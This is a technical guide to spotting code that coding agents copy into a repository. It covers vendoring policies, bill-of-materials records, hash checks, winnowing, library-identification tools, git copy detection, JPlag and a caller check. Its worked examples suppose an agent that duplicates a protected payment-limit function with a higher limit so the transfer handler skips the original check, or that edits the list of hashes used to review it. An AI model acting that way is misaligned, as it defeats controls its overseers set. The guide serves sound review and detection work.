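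### Debian, Fedora and Chromium

The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, all have written policies on bundled copies, but they ask contributors to record different things.

| Project | Default | What goes on record | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's *Embedded code copies* | Use Debian's own package of the library, not the copy | Which packages embed copies, even unused ones, and which are forks | A central list in the security tracker |
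| Fedora's *Bundled software policy* | Use the system's library where the original project allows it | The library's name and version, and any refusal by the original project to support system libraries | The package's build file |
| Chromium's *Adding third_party Libraries* | Put all outside code in the third_party directory | Source, version or revision, licence, update method, security relevance, local modifications and owners | Files beside the code |

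When someone reports a flaw in a library, Debian's central list lets a security team look up the library's copies and forks and check each for the same flaw. Fedora's record is a one-line tag, `Provides: bundled(<libname>) = <version>`, which LWN, a news site about Linux, quoted when Fedora adopted the rule in 2015.

The tag can be hard to fill in. In a message to Fedora's developers, Miller (2017) passed on a count of 244 packages that declared bundled code without a version, which hampered audits and vulnerability tracking. Packagers replied that some libraries never publish releases, that some copies had changed too much to match any release, and that sometimes nobody could work out the version. The name could be uncertain too, and one contributor listed three reasonable names for the same decompression code. Another suggested that a package without a version should receive every security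 report about the library. The count is old, but a reviewer would face the same problem if an agent pasted in code from an unreleased branch.

Chromium collects the most detail. Its template accepts a revision if the original has no version number, and under "Local Modifications" the contributor must either list the changes or write "None", which distinguishes an unmodified copy from one whose contributor forgot to fill in the field. If the copy lies between two public versions, the contributor gives the lower one, because Chromium prefers false alarms about vulnerabilities to missing real ones. Chromium treats copies that have diverged too far to update as its own code, as FreeCAD does, but still asks for the closest upstream version so that scanners have a version to look up.

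An automatic check confirms that the file has the right format, but people have to check whether its contents are true. A new library needs approval from senior engineers and the security team, and reviews by specialists in third-party code. Later edits normally need no further approval from the security team or the third-party owners, so if an agent patches the library a year later, the entry stays correct only if someone remembers to update it.

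### The bill-of-materials entry for Change A

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components that can hold the same facts as VENDORED.md in a form scanners can process. SPDX's *Specifications* lists 3.0 as the current version of the SPDX format, and SPDX (2026) published a candidate for 3.1 in January for testing only. CycloneDX released version 1.7 of its format in October 2025.

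Suppose that the date library in Change A is called example-dates, that the agent copied from version 2.4.1 under the MIT licence, and that the pasted code occupies lines 41 to 240 of utils/dates.py. SPDX (2024), the specification of version 3.0.1, has an element called a Snippet for part of a file that comes from elsewhere. The record would contain these elements:

| Element | Contents for Change A |
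|---|---|
| File | name: utils/dates.py |
| Snippet | snippetFromFile: the File element; lineRange: 41 to 240 |
| Package | name: example-dates; packageVersion: 2.4.1; packageUrl: pkg:pypi/example-dates@2.4.1; verifiedUsing: the hash of the release archive |
| Relationship | from the Snippet, descendantOf, to the Package |
| Relationship | from the Snippet, hasConcludedLicense, to MIT |

snippetFromFile identifies the file that now contains the snippet, not the file it was copied from. A relationship records the origin. In SPDX's *RelationshipType*, descendantOf runs from the copy to the original, and copiedTo runs the other way. If the team later fixes a bug in the pasted code, patchedBy can link the snippet to the patch. Adding or removing lines higher up in utils/dates.py shifts the snippet's line range, which then needs updating. Moving the copied code to its own file avoids this.

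CycloneDX records a component's history in a block called pedigree. Its entry for Change A could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [{
    "type": "file",
    "name": "utils/dates.py",
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "library",
        "name": "example-dates",
        "version": "2.4.1",
        "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-dates@2.4.1",
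        "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }]
      }],
      "notes": "Lines 41-240 copied without changes."
    }
  }]
}
```

For a modified copy, CycloneDX's *Pedigree* also provides a list of patches, each of which can include the changed lines and the defect or vulnerability it resolves. According to documentation on the Perl software site MetaCPAN, the separate `variants` field covers code that is nearly identical to another component when nobody knows whether one derives from the other. A reviewer who has found a resemblance but no proof of copying should use `variants` and leave `ancestors` empty.

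Even a correct entry may do little for vulnerability scanning, as the Log4j test by Rasheed and colleagues showed for CycloneDX. A team can work around this by also listing example-dates 2.4.1 as a separate component. The scanner will then warn about flaws anywhere in the library, including code the agent didn't copy, so somebody has to dismiss the irrelevant warnings.

The format also does not guarantee that the inventory is true. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which made version 1.7 a formal standard, does not specify how to verify that an inventory is accurate or complete. It does let an inventory's author mark it as incomplete and record which person or tool supplied each fact. For agent-written changes, this record makes it possible to separate origins that the agent reported from origins that a person confirmed.

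### Checking a declared copy against its release

Once a declaration names an exact release, a program can test whether the vendored folder really matches it. Thunderbird's reviewers compare the hash of each bundled file with that of the official file, which shows whether the two are identical byte for byte. For a folder copied from a release archive, the check takes four steps:

1. Download the declared release from the registry.
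2. Compute the archive's hash and compare it with the recorded one, to make sure it is the archive that the contributor used.
3. Unpack the archive, and compare the hash of each vendored file with that of the corresponding file in the release.
4. Report every file that differs, and every file in the folder that the release does not contain.

Files have to be compared one by one because projects rarely keep a whole archive. One Chromium entry for the template library Jinja2 lists the version (3.1.2), the archive's address and its hash. According to the entry, Chromium kept only one source directory, the licence and the readme file, and added two files of its own. The folder therefore can't match the archive, but each file copied from the archive should match the original. The check has to allow the two added files and report any other additions.

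The originals should come from the registry, not from a list of hashes in the repository, because an agent that can edit the vendored code may be able to edit the list too.

The result is almost certain for unmodified files, but not for files with local patches. Correcting a single character in a vendored file produces a mismatch, just as replacing the whole file would. So does reformatting the file or converting its line endings. Chromium forbids contributors to reformat vendored source, so that a comparison with the upstream version shows only real changes. FreeCAD advises against modifying vendored code at all, because each upstream update would mean reapplying the patches.

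If the team must patch a vendored file, it can store the patch as a separate file next to the declaration. The program then applies the patch to a freshly downloaded original and compares the result with the vendored file. Any edit missing from the patch, including one made by an agent, causes a mismatch. The reviewer can read a patch of perhaps ten lines instead of a library of several thousand.

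Change A would fail this check even with a perfect declaration, because utils/dates.py already held other functions and its hash can't match that of any file in the library. Moving the pasted lines to a new file helps only if they make up a complete upstream file. For a fragment, the program has to compare text instead of hashes.

A match also doesn't show the quality of the release. An exact copy of a vulnerable version is still vulnerable, so Thunderbird also looks up the version.

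### Copies that nobody declares

The hash check and any vulnerability lookup based on the declarations cover only declared copies, so neither would examine Change A as the agent wrote it. Such records are also usually missing in open source, as He and colleagues found. An instruction file can require an agent to declare what it copies, but the agent may overlook the instruction or not recognise the code as someone else's. Debian has both a policy against embedded copies and a central list of them, yet it still points its contributors to several tools that search for copies. A team that adopts the rules above also needs to search for copies in all the code an agent adds, not only in the folders named in VENDORED.md.

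## Finding third-party code that no manifest declares

To find a copy that nobody declared, a program has to compare the code in a change with a large collection of published code. The comparison uses only the text, so it works the same way whether the agent pasted the code from a website, copied it from an installed package or reproduced it from its training data. Looking up whole files takes the fewest resources, but it misses a file with even one edit. Looking up short runs of code or single functions needs a special index, but can still find a copy when the rest of the file has changed. None of these methods finds a rewrite that shares no text with the original.

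### Whole-file hashes

Software Heritage is a public archive of source code that in 2022 held about 12 billion different files from more than 180 million projects. *Efficient Prior Publication Identification for Open Source Code* (Serafini and Zacchiroli, 2022) describes swh-scanner, which checks a folder against this archive. It hashes each file's contents, then computes each folder's hash from the hashes of everything inside it. If the archive contains the top folder's hash, it also contains every file in that folder, so the scanner can stop after one query. Otherwise, the scanner looks up each item in the folder and opens only the subfolders that are missing from the archive.

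In a test on 16,845 public code bases, the scanner looked up 15.4% of the files and folders on average, and 95% of the scans took less than a second. A private repository would need more queries, because the shortcut works only for folders the archive already holds. A merge gate needs to look up only the files that a change adds or edits, so the extra queries hardly matter there.

The scanner reports each file as known or unknown, without naming a library, version or licence. A known file isn't necessarily third-party code, because if the team publishes its own repository, the archive may hold those files too.

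The method can't find near matches because any edit changes the hash completely. The SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with 2fd4e1c6. If "dog" becomes "cog", the hash begins with de9f2c7f. You can't tell from the two hashes that the sentences differ by one letter. Stripping comments and spaces before hashing removes differences in layout, but this helps only if the archive also stores hashes of the stripped files.

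How much this matters depends on how people copy. Ishio, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Source File Set Search for Clone-and-Own Reuse Analysis*, examined 75 libraries copied into Firefox and Android and found edits in only 6.4% of the 13,720 files. They picked these two projects because both keep good records of what they copy. Woo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Centris*, looked at nearly 15,000 library copies that their tool reported in popular C and C++ projects. Only 60% of those copies included more than a tenth of the library's files unchanged.

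People also copy parts of files. One file in the Java diagram tool PlantUML holds three classes for writing animated images, and Zhao and colleagues found a project that had copied only one of them. About a tenth of the Java files in their sample contained more than one class.

A whole-file lookup also misses Change A, which added its lines to an existing file. A match is very strong evidence that the file existed elsewhere, but a miss is only weak evidence that it didn't.

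### Winnowing

A search for partial copies has to compare short pieces of code, but storing every piece of every public file would take an enormous index. Winnowing is a way to store only a few pieces per file and still be certain of finding any copy above a chosen length. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, developed it for documents of all kinds, and it works as follows for program code:

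1. Normalise the text. Remove spaces and comments, split the code into tokens (words, numbers and symbols), and replace every name with the same token, here V.
2. Compute a hash of every run of k tokens. Each run starts one token after the previous one, so the runs overlap.
3. Look at every window of w consecutive hashes and keep the smallest hash in it. If the smallest value occurs twice in a window, keep the one further to the right.
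4. Compare the hashes kept for one file with those kept for another. Each shared hash points to a probable shared run of code.

The method keeps few hashes because neighbouring windows often have the same smallest hash. On random data, it keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes for a window of w hashes, or roughly 2% for a window of 100.

#### The guaranteed length

Winnowing finds every shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens. A run of n tokens contains n − k + 1 runs of k tokens, so a run of w + k − 1 tokens contains w of them. Their hashes fill exactly one window, so if the longer run occurs in two files, the same window occurs in both. Winnowing chooses which hash to keep using only the values in the window, so it keeps the same hash for both files, and the comparison finds it.

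A shared run of k to w + k − 2 tokens may or may not produce a match. A run of fewer than k tokens can't produce one unless two different pieces of code have the same hash.

The proof fails for simpler ways of choosing hashes. If a program keeps every 50th hash, one extra token at the top of a file shifts all the positions, and the copy may share no kept hashes with the original. An older method keeps every hash divisible by a fixed number. Insertions don't break this method, but it can't guarantee finding a copy, because a long stretch of text may contain no such hash. In half a million web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters with no hash divisible by 50.

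#### An example with k = 3 and w = 4

With these values, the guaranteed length is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 tokens. Suppose a date library contains the line `if month > 12: raise ValueError(message)`. Normalising turns it into ten tokens, which form eight runs of three. The hash values are made up:

```text
if V > 12 : raise V ( V )

if V >         62
V > 12         35
> 12 :         81
12 : raise     17
: raise V      48
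raise V (      90
V ( V          26
( V )          73
```

The five windows and their smallest values are:

```text
62 35 81 17    keep 17
35 81 17 48    keep 17
81 17 48 90    keep 17
17 48 90 26    keep 17
48 90 26 73    keep 26
```

The index therefore stores 17 and 26 for this line.

Now an agent pastes the line below `count = 0` and renames `month` to `m`. The new name makes no difference after normalising. The extra line adds three runs at the start, with the hashes 55, 20 and 94. The copy has eight windows, whose smallest hashes are 20, 20, 35, 17, 17, 17, 17 and 26. The search finds the copy because it shares 17 and 26 with the original.

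If the agent had written `if m > 12: return None` instead, only the first five tokens would match the library's. The hashes would be 62, 35, 81, 40 and 58, and 35 would be the hash selected from both windows. The index has no 35 for the library's line, so the search would find nothing, even though the two lines share three hashes. A match is guaranteed only when at least six tokens in a row are the same. A five-token match would also be weak evidence of copying, since any program that handles months may compare a number with 12.

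#### Choosing k and excluding permitted code

The value of k sets how short a match can be. Schleimer and colleagues report a fairly sharp lower limit on k for each kind of document, based on years of running MOSS, a service that compares students' programming assignments. Most matches are real copies when k is above this limit, but obvious false alarms become common just below it. Their trials were informal, so a team would have to find the limit for its own code. A larger w makes the index smaller but raises the guaranteed length.

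MOSS also lets an instructor submit code that students may copy. The service fingerprints that code and discards any match with it. A team could treat licence headers, generated files and everything listed in VENDORED.md the same way, so that the search reports only undeclared copies.

### Finding the library behind a match

Copied code often matches many public projects, because libraries contain copies of other libraries. For example, the database program ArangoDB and the cryptocurrency project Ripple both contain code from the storage library RocksDB. A tool that only looks for shared code wrongly reports that ArangoDB copied from Ripple. Woo and colleagues found 411 such errors among the 422 libraries that an earlier tool, DéjàVu, had reported for ArangoDB.

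Three research tools try to solve this by removing shared code from their databases. The usual measures of their success are precision, the share of reported libraries that are correct, and recall, the share of real copies the tool finds.

#### CENTRIS

CENTRIS compares functions against a database of 10,241 C and C++ projects in 229,326 versions. The database stores each function only once per project, even if it occurs in many versions. Similar functions get similar hashes, unlike with SHA-1, so a lightly edited function still counts as a match.

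CENTRIS cleans up Ripple's entry by first counting the functions that Ripple shares with RocksDB and that appeared in RocksDB no later than in Ripple. If these make up at least 10% of RocksDB, the tool treats Ripple as having borrowed code and removes all the shared functions from Ripple's entry. A search of ArangoDB then reports Ripple only if at least 10% of Ripple's remaining functions occur there. In a test on four projects, precision was 95% with this step and 5% without it.

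CENTRIS identifies the version of a copied library by giving more weight to functions that occur in few versions. If a library has n versions and a function occurs in v of them, a match with that function adds log(n/v) to the score of each of those v versions. In a library with ten versions, a function that occurs in all ten adds nothing, while a function that occurs in only two adds about 1.6 to each. CENTRIS chooses the version with the highest score, which was correct for 91.5% of 682 copies of three well-documented libraries and for 86% to 88% of the edited copies.

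The reported precision is 91% and the recall 94%, but the recall accounts for only one kind of miss, in which a project copied less than 10% of a library's own functions. Woo and colleagues could not count copies from libraries outside the database.

Later tests of CENTRIS found lower figures. In *OSSFP*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured 64% precision and 57% recall on 657 copies they had identified by hand. In *Third-Party Library Dependency for Large-Scale SCA in the C/C++ Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested how well CENTRIS works out which libraries contain which others, a step its filtering depends on, and measured 36% precision and 49% recall. Both teams were presenting their own tools, but Wu and colleagues started from known copies rather than CENTRIS's own reports, so their figures are probably a better guide to what a new user would see.

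#### OSSFP

A fixed 10% limit misses small copies. Chromium contains one file from Stringencoders, a library for encoding text, with three functions that make up about 1% of the library. OSSFP was built to catch such cases. It reports a library after a single matching function, so it has to be strict about which functions it stores. It removes three kinds:

- functions that appeared earlier in another library
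- very simple functions, such as those that only return zero, which it recognises by their length, number of branches and variety of symbols
- functions that occur in many libraries, such as one that computes an absolute value

About 1% of all functions remain, from 23,427 projects. OSSFP reached 90% precision and 91% recall on 896 copies in 100 projects. The researchers identified these copies by folder names such as 3rdparty, so the test is weaker evidence of how well OSSFP finds a fragment pasted into ordinary code. OSSFP also needs an exact match for each function, apart from spacing and comments. A function with a renamed variable no longer matches, though others from the same library may still match.

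#### JC-Finder

JC-Finder, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2025, compares whole classes because Java developers tend to copy the functions of a class together. It turns each class into a tree that records the code's structure, with names and values replaced by their types. The tree's hash stays the same if someone renames variables or reorders statements.

JC-Finder then removes test classes, classes without real logic, and the least central half of each library's classes, judged by how the classes depend on one another. If several libraries contain the same class, it keeps the class only for the library that released it first. It reports a library if even one class matches, and lists the versions containing that class rather than a single version.

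In 1,000 Java projects, 68 of which contained confirmed copies, JC-Finder found almost all of the copies, with a recall of 99%. Its precision was 70%, which implies about 71 wrong reports across the 1,000 projects, so at most 8% of the 932 projects without a confirmed copy received one. Some of the wrong reports concerned real copies, such as an old Base64 encoder class that developers had taken from personal websites. The test counted these as errors because no library in the database was the true source.

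| Tool | What has to match | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENTRIS | 10% of a library's own functions, allowing small edits | Its own reports for 10,241 C/C++ projects | 91% | 94% |
| CENTRIS, tested by Wu and colleagues | The same | 657 copies in C/C++ projects | 64% | 57% |
| OSSFP | One function, apart from spacing and comments | 896 copies in 100 C/C++ projects | 90% | 91% |
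| OSSFP with a smaller database | The same | 657 copies in C/C++ projects | 68% | 92% |
| CENTRIS adapted to Java | 15% of a library's own functions | 1,000 Java projects | 27% | 71% |
| JC-Finder | One class, ignoring names and order | 1,000 Java projects | 70% | 99% |

### Searching with a whole folder

An agent may also add an entire library as a folder. Many of the folder's files will then match the same source, and a search can combine those matches to identify it. Ishio and colleagues built such a search on a database of about 10 million source files from Debian packages.

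To measure how similar two files are, the search splits each into runs of three tokens and divides the number of runs they share by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair of files would take too long, so the search first estimates it from a 2,048-bit signature of each file and calculates the exact value only for promising pairs. For each package, it then adds up the best similarity for each file in the folder, and it ranks the packages by their totals. It drops a package if another matches every file at least as well and at least one file better.

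The similarity search ranked the right package and version first for 73% of the 75 libraries copied into Firefox and Android, and in the top five for 91%. A search with SHA-1 hashes ranked it in the top five for 77%, or 84% when it also dropped the weaker packages, so that filter accounts for about half of the improvement. The similarity search took 50 seconds for a typical folder, and the hash search took 2 seconds.

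The results also show that a copy can combine files from different versions of its source. Android's copy of the image library libpng was closest to version 1.2.46, but one file was identical to the one in version 1.2.49, which fixed a known vulnerability. A scanner that relied only on the version number 1.2.46 would have wrongly reported that vulnerability.

### Scanners and code assistants

Teams can install several tools that use these methods. SCANOSS provides an open scanner and an open database, and uses winnowing to find partial copies. In 2022, according to Serafini and Zacchiroli, the database was about as large as Software Heritage. A team evaluating a winnowing scanner needs to know its k and w, because the shortest copy the scanner is certain to find is w + k − 1 characters or tokens long, depending on the tool.

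The security company Snyk offers a command-line scanner that sends hashes of whole files to its server. When Wu and colleagues ran it on their 896 copies, it had a precision of 62% and a recall of 29%. The test dates from 2023 and covered only C and C++, but one would expect low recall from whole-file hashes.

Some code assistants compare their suggestions with public code. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could check a suggestion together with the code around it, about 150 characters in all, against public repositories on GitHub. If it found a match, it could hide the suggestion or show where the matching code came from. It didn't search code published elsewhere. This kind of check also misses files that an agent copies with a shell command, because the model never writes out their text, so a team would still need to scan the finished change.

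All of these searches need source code. Liu reports in *Understanding the Limitations of C/C++ Binary Third-Party Library Detection Tool* (2026) that tools for compiled C and C++ code find fewer than 60% of libraries on average, with precision of about 75%. Rejecting compiled files at the merge gate, for example by file extension, is easier than working out what they contain.

### Searching Change A

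For Change A, the team should search with the added lines alone. The helper functions already in utils/dates.py would only dilute the result.

Suppose the 200 pasted lines contain about 1,600 tokens and the scanner uses k = 25 and w = 40. It will then always find any shared run of 64 tokens, or about eight lines. It would store around 77 hashes for the pasted code, and nearly all of them would match the library. A few edits would remove only some of these matches.

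A tool's similarity score depends on whether it measures the share of added lines that were copied or the share of the library that was copied. Nearly 100% of the added lines come from example-dates, but if the library has 10,000 lines, the agent copied only 2% of it. A merge gate should use the share of added lines, because the other figure depends on how much code the library contains that the agent didn't copy.

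The same problem affects the tools that identify libraries. If the pasted code contains eight of the library's 150 functions, or about 5%, a tool with CENTRIS's 10% threshold would report nothing. OSSFP's approach would report the library if one of the eight functions was distinctive and unedited. But the databases in these studies cover C, C++ and Java, so a team with a Python service would have to build its own from packages in the Python registry. This mostly takes computing time, and Wu and colleagues needed about eight days for their 23,427 projects.

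Folder search works poorly here because it compares whole files. If the 200 lines come from a library file of 1,000 lines and utils/dates.py now has 240, the two files share roughly 200 of 1,040 lines, a similarity of about 0.19. Ishio and colleagues ignored file pairs with a similarity below 0.6.

A match gives the reviewer a library name, one or more possible versions and the matching lines. If VENDORED.md has no entry for those lines, the change breaks the team's rule on third-party code.

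### When the search goes wrong

#### The original is missing from the database

A search can't find code missing from its database, such as another company's private code, a package released after the last update or a class from somebody's website. Public registries also have gaps. Of the 543,286 Java library versions that Zhao and colleagues collected, 158,316 came without source code.

A missing library can also cause false reports. If the database lacks library N but contains library A, which includes a copy of N, the tool attributes N's code to A. It then reports A in any project that copied N. This caused 53 of OSSFP's 87 errors. When Wu and colleagues reduced the database to the libraries that CENTRIS covers, OSSFP's precision fell from 90% to 68%, while its recall stayed above 90%.

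A team can test a scanner's coverage by submitting pieces of a few dozen libraries that the team's agents are likely to copy. The share of pieces the scanner recognises is a more useful measure than a vendor's count of indexed files.

#### The copy is too short

Copies below the guaranteed length may pass unnoticed, and lowering k to catch them causes false alarms. Most copies of a few lines do little harm, but a copy's size is a weak guide to its risk. The game engine Godot had copied just one file from a library for reading JPEG images, and Woo and colleagues found that the file contained a known vulnerability that an attacker could trigger with a malicious image. The file was long enough for CENTRIS to find, but CENTRIS might miss a single faulty function of five lines.

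#### Programmers write the same thing independently

Almost every date library tests for leap years with some form of `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, which is 19 tokens long. A scanner with k = 10 could report this expression alone as a copy, but one with k = 25 could not.

Raising the required share of matching functions doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a Java project for environmental data in which 417 of 1,066 functions, most of them trivial, resembled functions in Infinispan, an unrelated storage system. The project had copied code from another library, netCDF, but only 223 of 1,067 functions matched in that comparison. Any threshold low enough to detect netCDF would also falsely detect Infinispan, which is why JC-Finder and OSSFP remove trivial code before comparing.

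#### The report names the wrong source

Most tools assume that the project with the oldest copy wrote the code. Jahanshahi and colleagues assume the same for whole files, crediting the repository with the earliest commit. But the copy with the earliest date isn't always the original. The testing library GoogleTest published no tagged version between September 2013 and August 2016, while other projects kept copying its latest code. Wu and colleagues found that some of these copies looked older than the original, so the tool OSSFP credited GoogleTest's functions to a project that had copied them.

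Folder search can make similar mistakes, although it doesn't use dates. It matched Android's copy of the XML library Expat to a JavaScript package that contains all of Expat plus one generated file that Android also has. It matched Android's copy of zlib to another project because Debian had left some of zlib's files out of its zlib package for licensing reasons.

In all these cases the tool correctly identified the code as third-party but named the wrong source. The published precision figures count this as an error, just like a false alarm about code the team wrote itself, but at a merge gate a report with the wrong source still correctly stops an undeclared copy. However, a vulnerability lookup or licence check based on that source may clear code that has a problem. Before filling in VENDORED.md, a reviewer should open the matching file, read its copyright notice, and compare the pasted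 lines with the release named in the report.

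## Finding copies of a protected module in the same repository

Change B is easier to find than Change A because the team already has the possible originals, which are the files in payments/. The repository always holds their current text, so the search needs no database of published packages.

A program can compare every changed file with every protected file. Five protected files and ten changed ones require only fifty comparisons, so the program can read both files in full, whereas winnowing compares a selection of fingerprints. It is also usually clear which file was copied, because the protected file existed first.

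### Git's copy detection

The version control system Git doesn't record that a file began as a copy, but it can detect copies when someone asks for a diff, a list of the differences between two versions. With the option -C, Git compares each new file with the old contents of the files that the same change edits or deletes. By default, it reports a copy if the new file is at least 50% similar to one of them, though the team can choose another percentage.

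In Change B, the original is a file that the change doesn't touch, so -C alone misses it. The option --find-copies-harder adds unmodified files to the possible sources, which makes the diff slower. For Change B, the two commands would print something like this:

```text
git diff -C --name-status main change-b
M     transfers/api.py
A     transfers/limits.py

git diff -C --find-copies-harder --name-status main change-b
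M     transfers/api.py
C098  payments/limits.py   transfers/limits.py
```

"A" stands for an added file, "M" for a modified one and "C098" for a copy that is 98% similar. Even with the second command, Git misses several kinds of copy:

- **Copies inside existing files.** Git looks for copies only among new files. If the agent had pasted check_limit into transfers/api.py, Git would show an ordinary edit. The option -B helps if the agent replaced most of an existing file, because Git then treats the file as deleted and created again.
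- **Copies surrounded by new code.** If the sixty lines from payments/limits.py sit in a new file with 150 other lines, the similarity falls below 50%.
- **Copies with new names.** Git compares literal text, so renaming a variable changes every line that contains it.
- **Copies seen through a path filter.** A reviewer who asks only for the differences in transfers/ removes payments/limits.py from the comparison before Git looks for copies.

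A reviewer can look for pasted fragments with git blame, which shows the commit that each line of a file came from. According to Git's manual, giving the option -C once finds lines copied from other files that the same commit modified. Giving it twice also searches the other files in the commit that created the file, which is enough for Change B. A reviewer needs to give the option three times to find code pasted into a file that already existed, because only then does the search cover files in any commit. Git blame detects a copy only if the text matches literally and contains a minimum number of letters and digits.

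### JPlag

JPlag is a program for finding copied student assignments, and it handles renamed variables better because it compares the structure of the code. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002), in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, describe how it scores a pair of programs:

1. Turn each program into a list of syntax tokens, such as "start of a function", "assignment" or "call". Drop comments, spacing and names, and by default also the operators and values inside expressions.
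2. Find the longest run of tokens that occurs in both lists. Ignore runs shorter than a minimum length, which is 9 tokens by default for Java.
3. Mark the tokens of that run as used in both lists. A marked run is called a tile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the unmarked tokens until no shared run of the minimum length is left.
5. Add up the lengths of the tiles. For programs A and B, the similarity is 2 × (tokens in tiles) / (tokens in A + tokens in B).

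Taking long runs first makes chance matches less likely. The order of the tiles doesn't matter, so moving a function to another place in the file barely lowers the score. Each token can be used only once, so if a file contains the same function twice, only one copy counts toward the score.

#### The copy of check_limit

The short version of payments/limits.py turns into seven tokens, with slightly simplified names:

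```text
MAX_TRANSFER = 10_000             ASSIGN
def check_limit(amount):          BEGIN_FUNCTION
    if amount > MAX_TRANSFER:     BEGIN_IF
        raise LimitError(amount)  RAISE  CALL
                                  END_IF  END_FUNCTION
```

The copy in Change B has 50_000 in the first line. JPlag drops the number, so the two token lists are identical. The first round finds one tile of seven tokens, and the similarity is 2 × 7 / (7 + 7), or 100%.

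Now suppose the agent also added a line that logs the amount before the function raises the error. The copy then has eight tokens:

```text
Original:  ASSIGN BEGIN_FUNCTION BEGIN_IF      RAISE CALL END_IF END_FUNCTION
Copy:      ASSIGN BEGIN_FUNCTION BEGIN_IF CALL RAISE CALL END_IF END_FUNCTION
```

With a minimum length of 3, the first round marks the last four tokens of each list, and the second marks the first three. Only the call in the new line is left unmarked, so the similarity is 2 × 7 / (7 + 8), or 93%. With a minimum length of 4, the three-token tile is too short to count, and the similarity drops to 53%.

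The minimum length therefore matters a lot for short functions. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024), a study of solutions from online programming courses, found that JPlag skips Python programs with fewer than 12 tokens. In one dataset, JPlag could process every solution for only 5.3% of the tasks. It would skip the short version of check_limit too, but the real module has about sixty lines and would probably be long enough.

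A score of 100% also doesn't mean the two files behave alike. JPlag gives the same score whether the copy allows transfers of 10,000 or 50,000. After a match, the reviewer should run an ordinary diff on the two files. For Change B, the diff shows a single changed line.

#### Running JPlag on a repository

JPlag can check new directories against old ones, so a team can put the changed files in the new directories and the protected files in the old ones. Like MOSS, it can ignore matches with permitted code, such as a template that many files share. It runs locally and uploads no source code. In October 2024, its Python support was listed as beta, for Python 3.6, so a team should check that it can read newer syntax.

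The comparison is fast enough for this use. Prechelt and colleagues compared all 4,851 pairs among 99 programs of roughly 250 lines each in about six seconds, on a computer from around 2001.

#### Measured errors

Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on four sets of student programs and decided which pairs were copies by reading the programs. The students in each set had all solved the same task, so most pairs are independent implementations of it. That makes copies harder to pick out than in a typical repository, where most changed files have nothing to do with payments.

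| Task | Average length | Pairs without copying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply permutations | 43 lines | 1,764 | With a threshold of 50%, JPlag found 4 of 6 copied pairs and wrongly flagged 7 others |
| Group numbers into clusters | 118 lines | 496 | There were no copies, and the highest score was 27% |
| Find the maximum flow in a network | 236 lines | 376 | Any threshold from 47% to 85% separated the 2 copied pairs from the rest |
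| Write a small graphical game | 263 lines | 1,707 | Any threshold from 44% to 56% separated the 4 copied pairs from the rest |

The permutation programs are the closest in length to payments/limits.py. They are so short and so similar that the researchers could not be sure the six pairs were copies. MOSS found at most a third of those pairs, even at the lowest threshold tested. For the longer programs, it did about as well as JPlag.

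The researchers also asked volunteers to disguise copies of the permutation and game programs, and most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on it. With a threshold of 50%, JPlag recognised 92% of the related pairs for the game and 73% for the permutations. *JPlag* (2000), an earlier report on these tests by the same researchers, explains that this success depends on the copier being lazy, because a good disguise needs edits throughout the program. A coding agent can make that many edits in a minute, even when it is only tidying the code, so these rates may not hold for copies that agents have reworked.

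JPlag can now join neighbouring matches separated by a few extra tokens, such as the logging call in the example. To help detect copies altered by AI, Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) propose matching tokens of similar types as well as identical ones. But JPlag still mainly captures surface similarity, as *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) notes, so it would probably give Change C a low score.

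### Average, maximum and directional similarity

As in the search for Change A, when one text is much longer than the other, the score depends heavily on what the tool divides by. Suppose an agent pastes a whole 300-token protected module into a file, bringing the file to 3,000 tokens. In another change, it copies one 150-token function from a 3,000-token protected module into a new file of 160 tokens.

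| Measure | Whole module pasted into a long file | One function taken from a long module |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the protected file found in the changed file | 100% | 5% |
| Share of the changed file found in the protected file | 10% | 94% |
| Similarity by the formula of Prechelt and colleagues | 18% | 9% |
| Plain average of the two shares | 55% | 49% |
| Maximum of the two shares | 100% | 94% |

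Both changes contain a complete copy of protected code, but the formula in step 5 scores them at 18% and 9%, so a 50% threshold would miss both.

Average similarity has more than one definition. JPlag's help page *Match ranking* defines it as the plain average of the two shares, which is 55% in the first case. The two definitions agree only when both files have the same length or share nothing, so a team should check which one its version uses before copying a threshold from elsewhere. The help page recommends the maximum for programs of very different sizes.

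The maximum can raise false alarms on tiny files. For example, a new file that only defines two error classes may match part of almost any module and score 100%. Also requiring a minimum number of shared tokens removes most of these false alarms.

A directional score is useful when the team knows what it wants to protect. To check whether someone has copied the transfer limit, the tool can split payments/limits.py into functions and compute the share of each function that occurs in the changed file. The length of the changed file doesn't affect this score. Very short functions are still a problem, because a few tokens can match by chance or fall below the minimum length.

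### The caller check

A protected function controls the program only where other code calls it. Both Change B and Change C take effect when the transfer handler stops calling the original check_limit. A program can look for this directly, without comparing any text:

1. Parse the code on the main branch and work out which function each call leads to, following the imports.
2. List every function that calls a protected function, either directly or through other functions.
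3. Apply the proposed change and make the same list again.
4. Flag every function that was on the first list, still exists, and is missing from the second.

Suppose the handler is a function called receive in transfers/api.py, and a function for refunds also calls check_limit. The lists for Change B would be:

```text
Functions that call payments.limits.check_limit
  main branch:    transfers.api.receive, payments.refunds.issue
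  with Change B:  payments.refunds.issue
  lost:           transfers.api.receive
```

Step 1 has to follow the imports because a plain text search would find check_limit(amount) in the handler both before and after Change B. Only the handler's import has changed. Similarly, the reuse measure that Ma and colleagues built for RepoReuse reads calls from the parsed code and doesn't count a call to a function that the agent has redefined locally under the same name.

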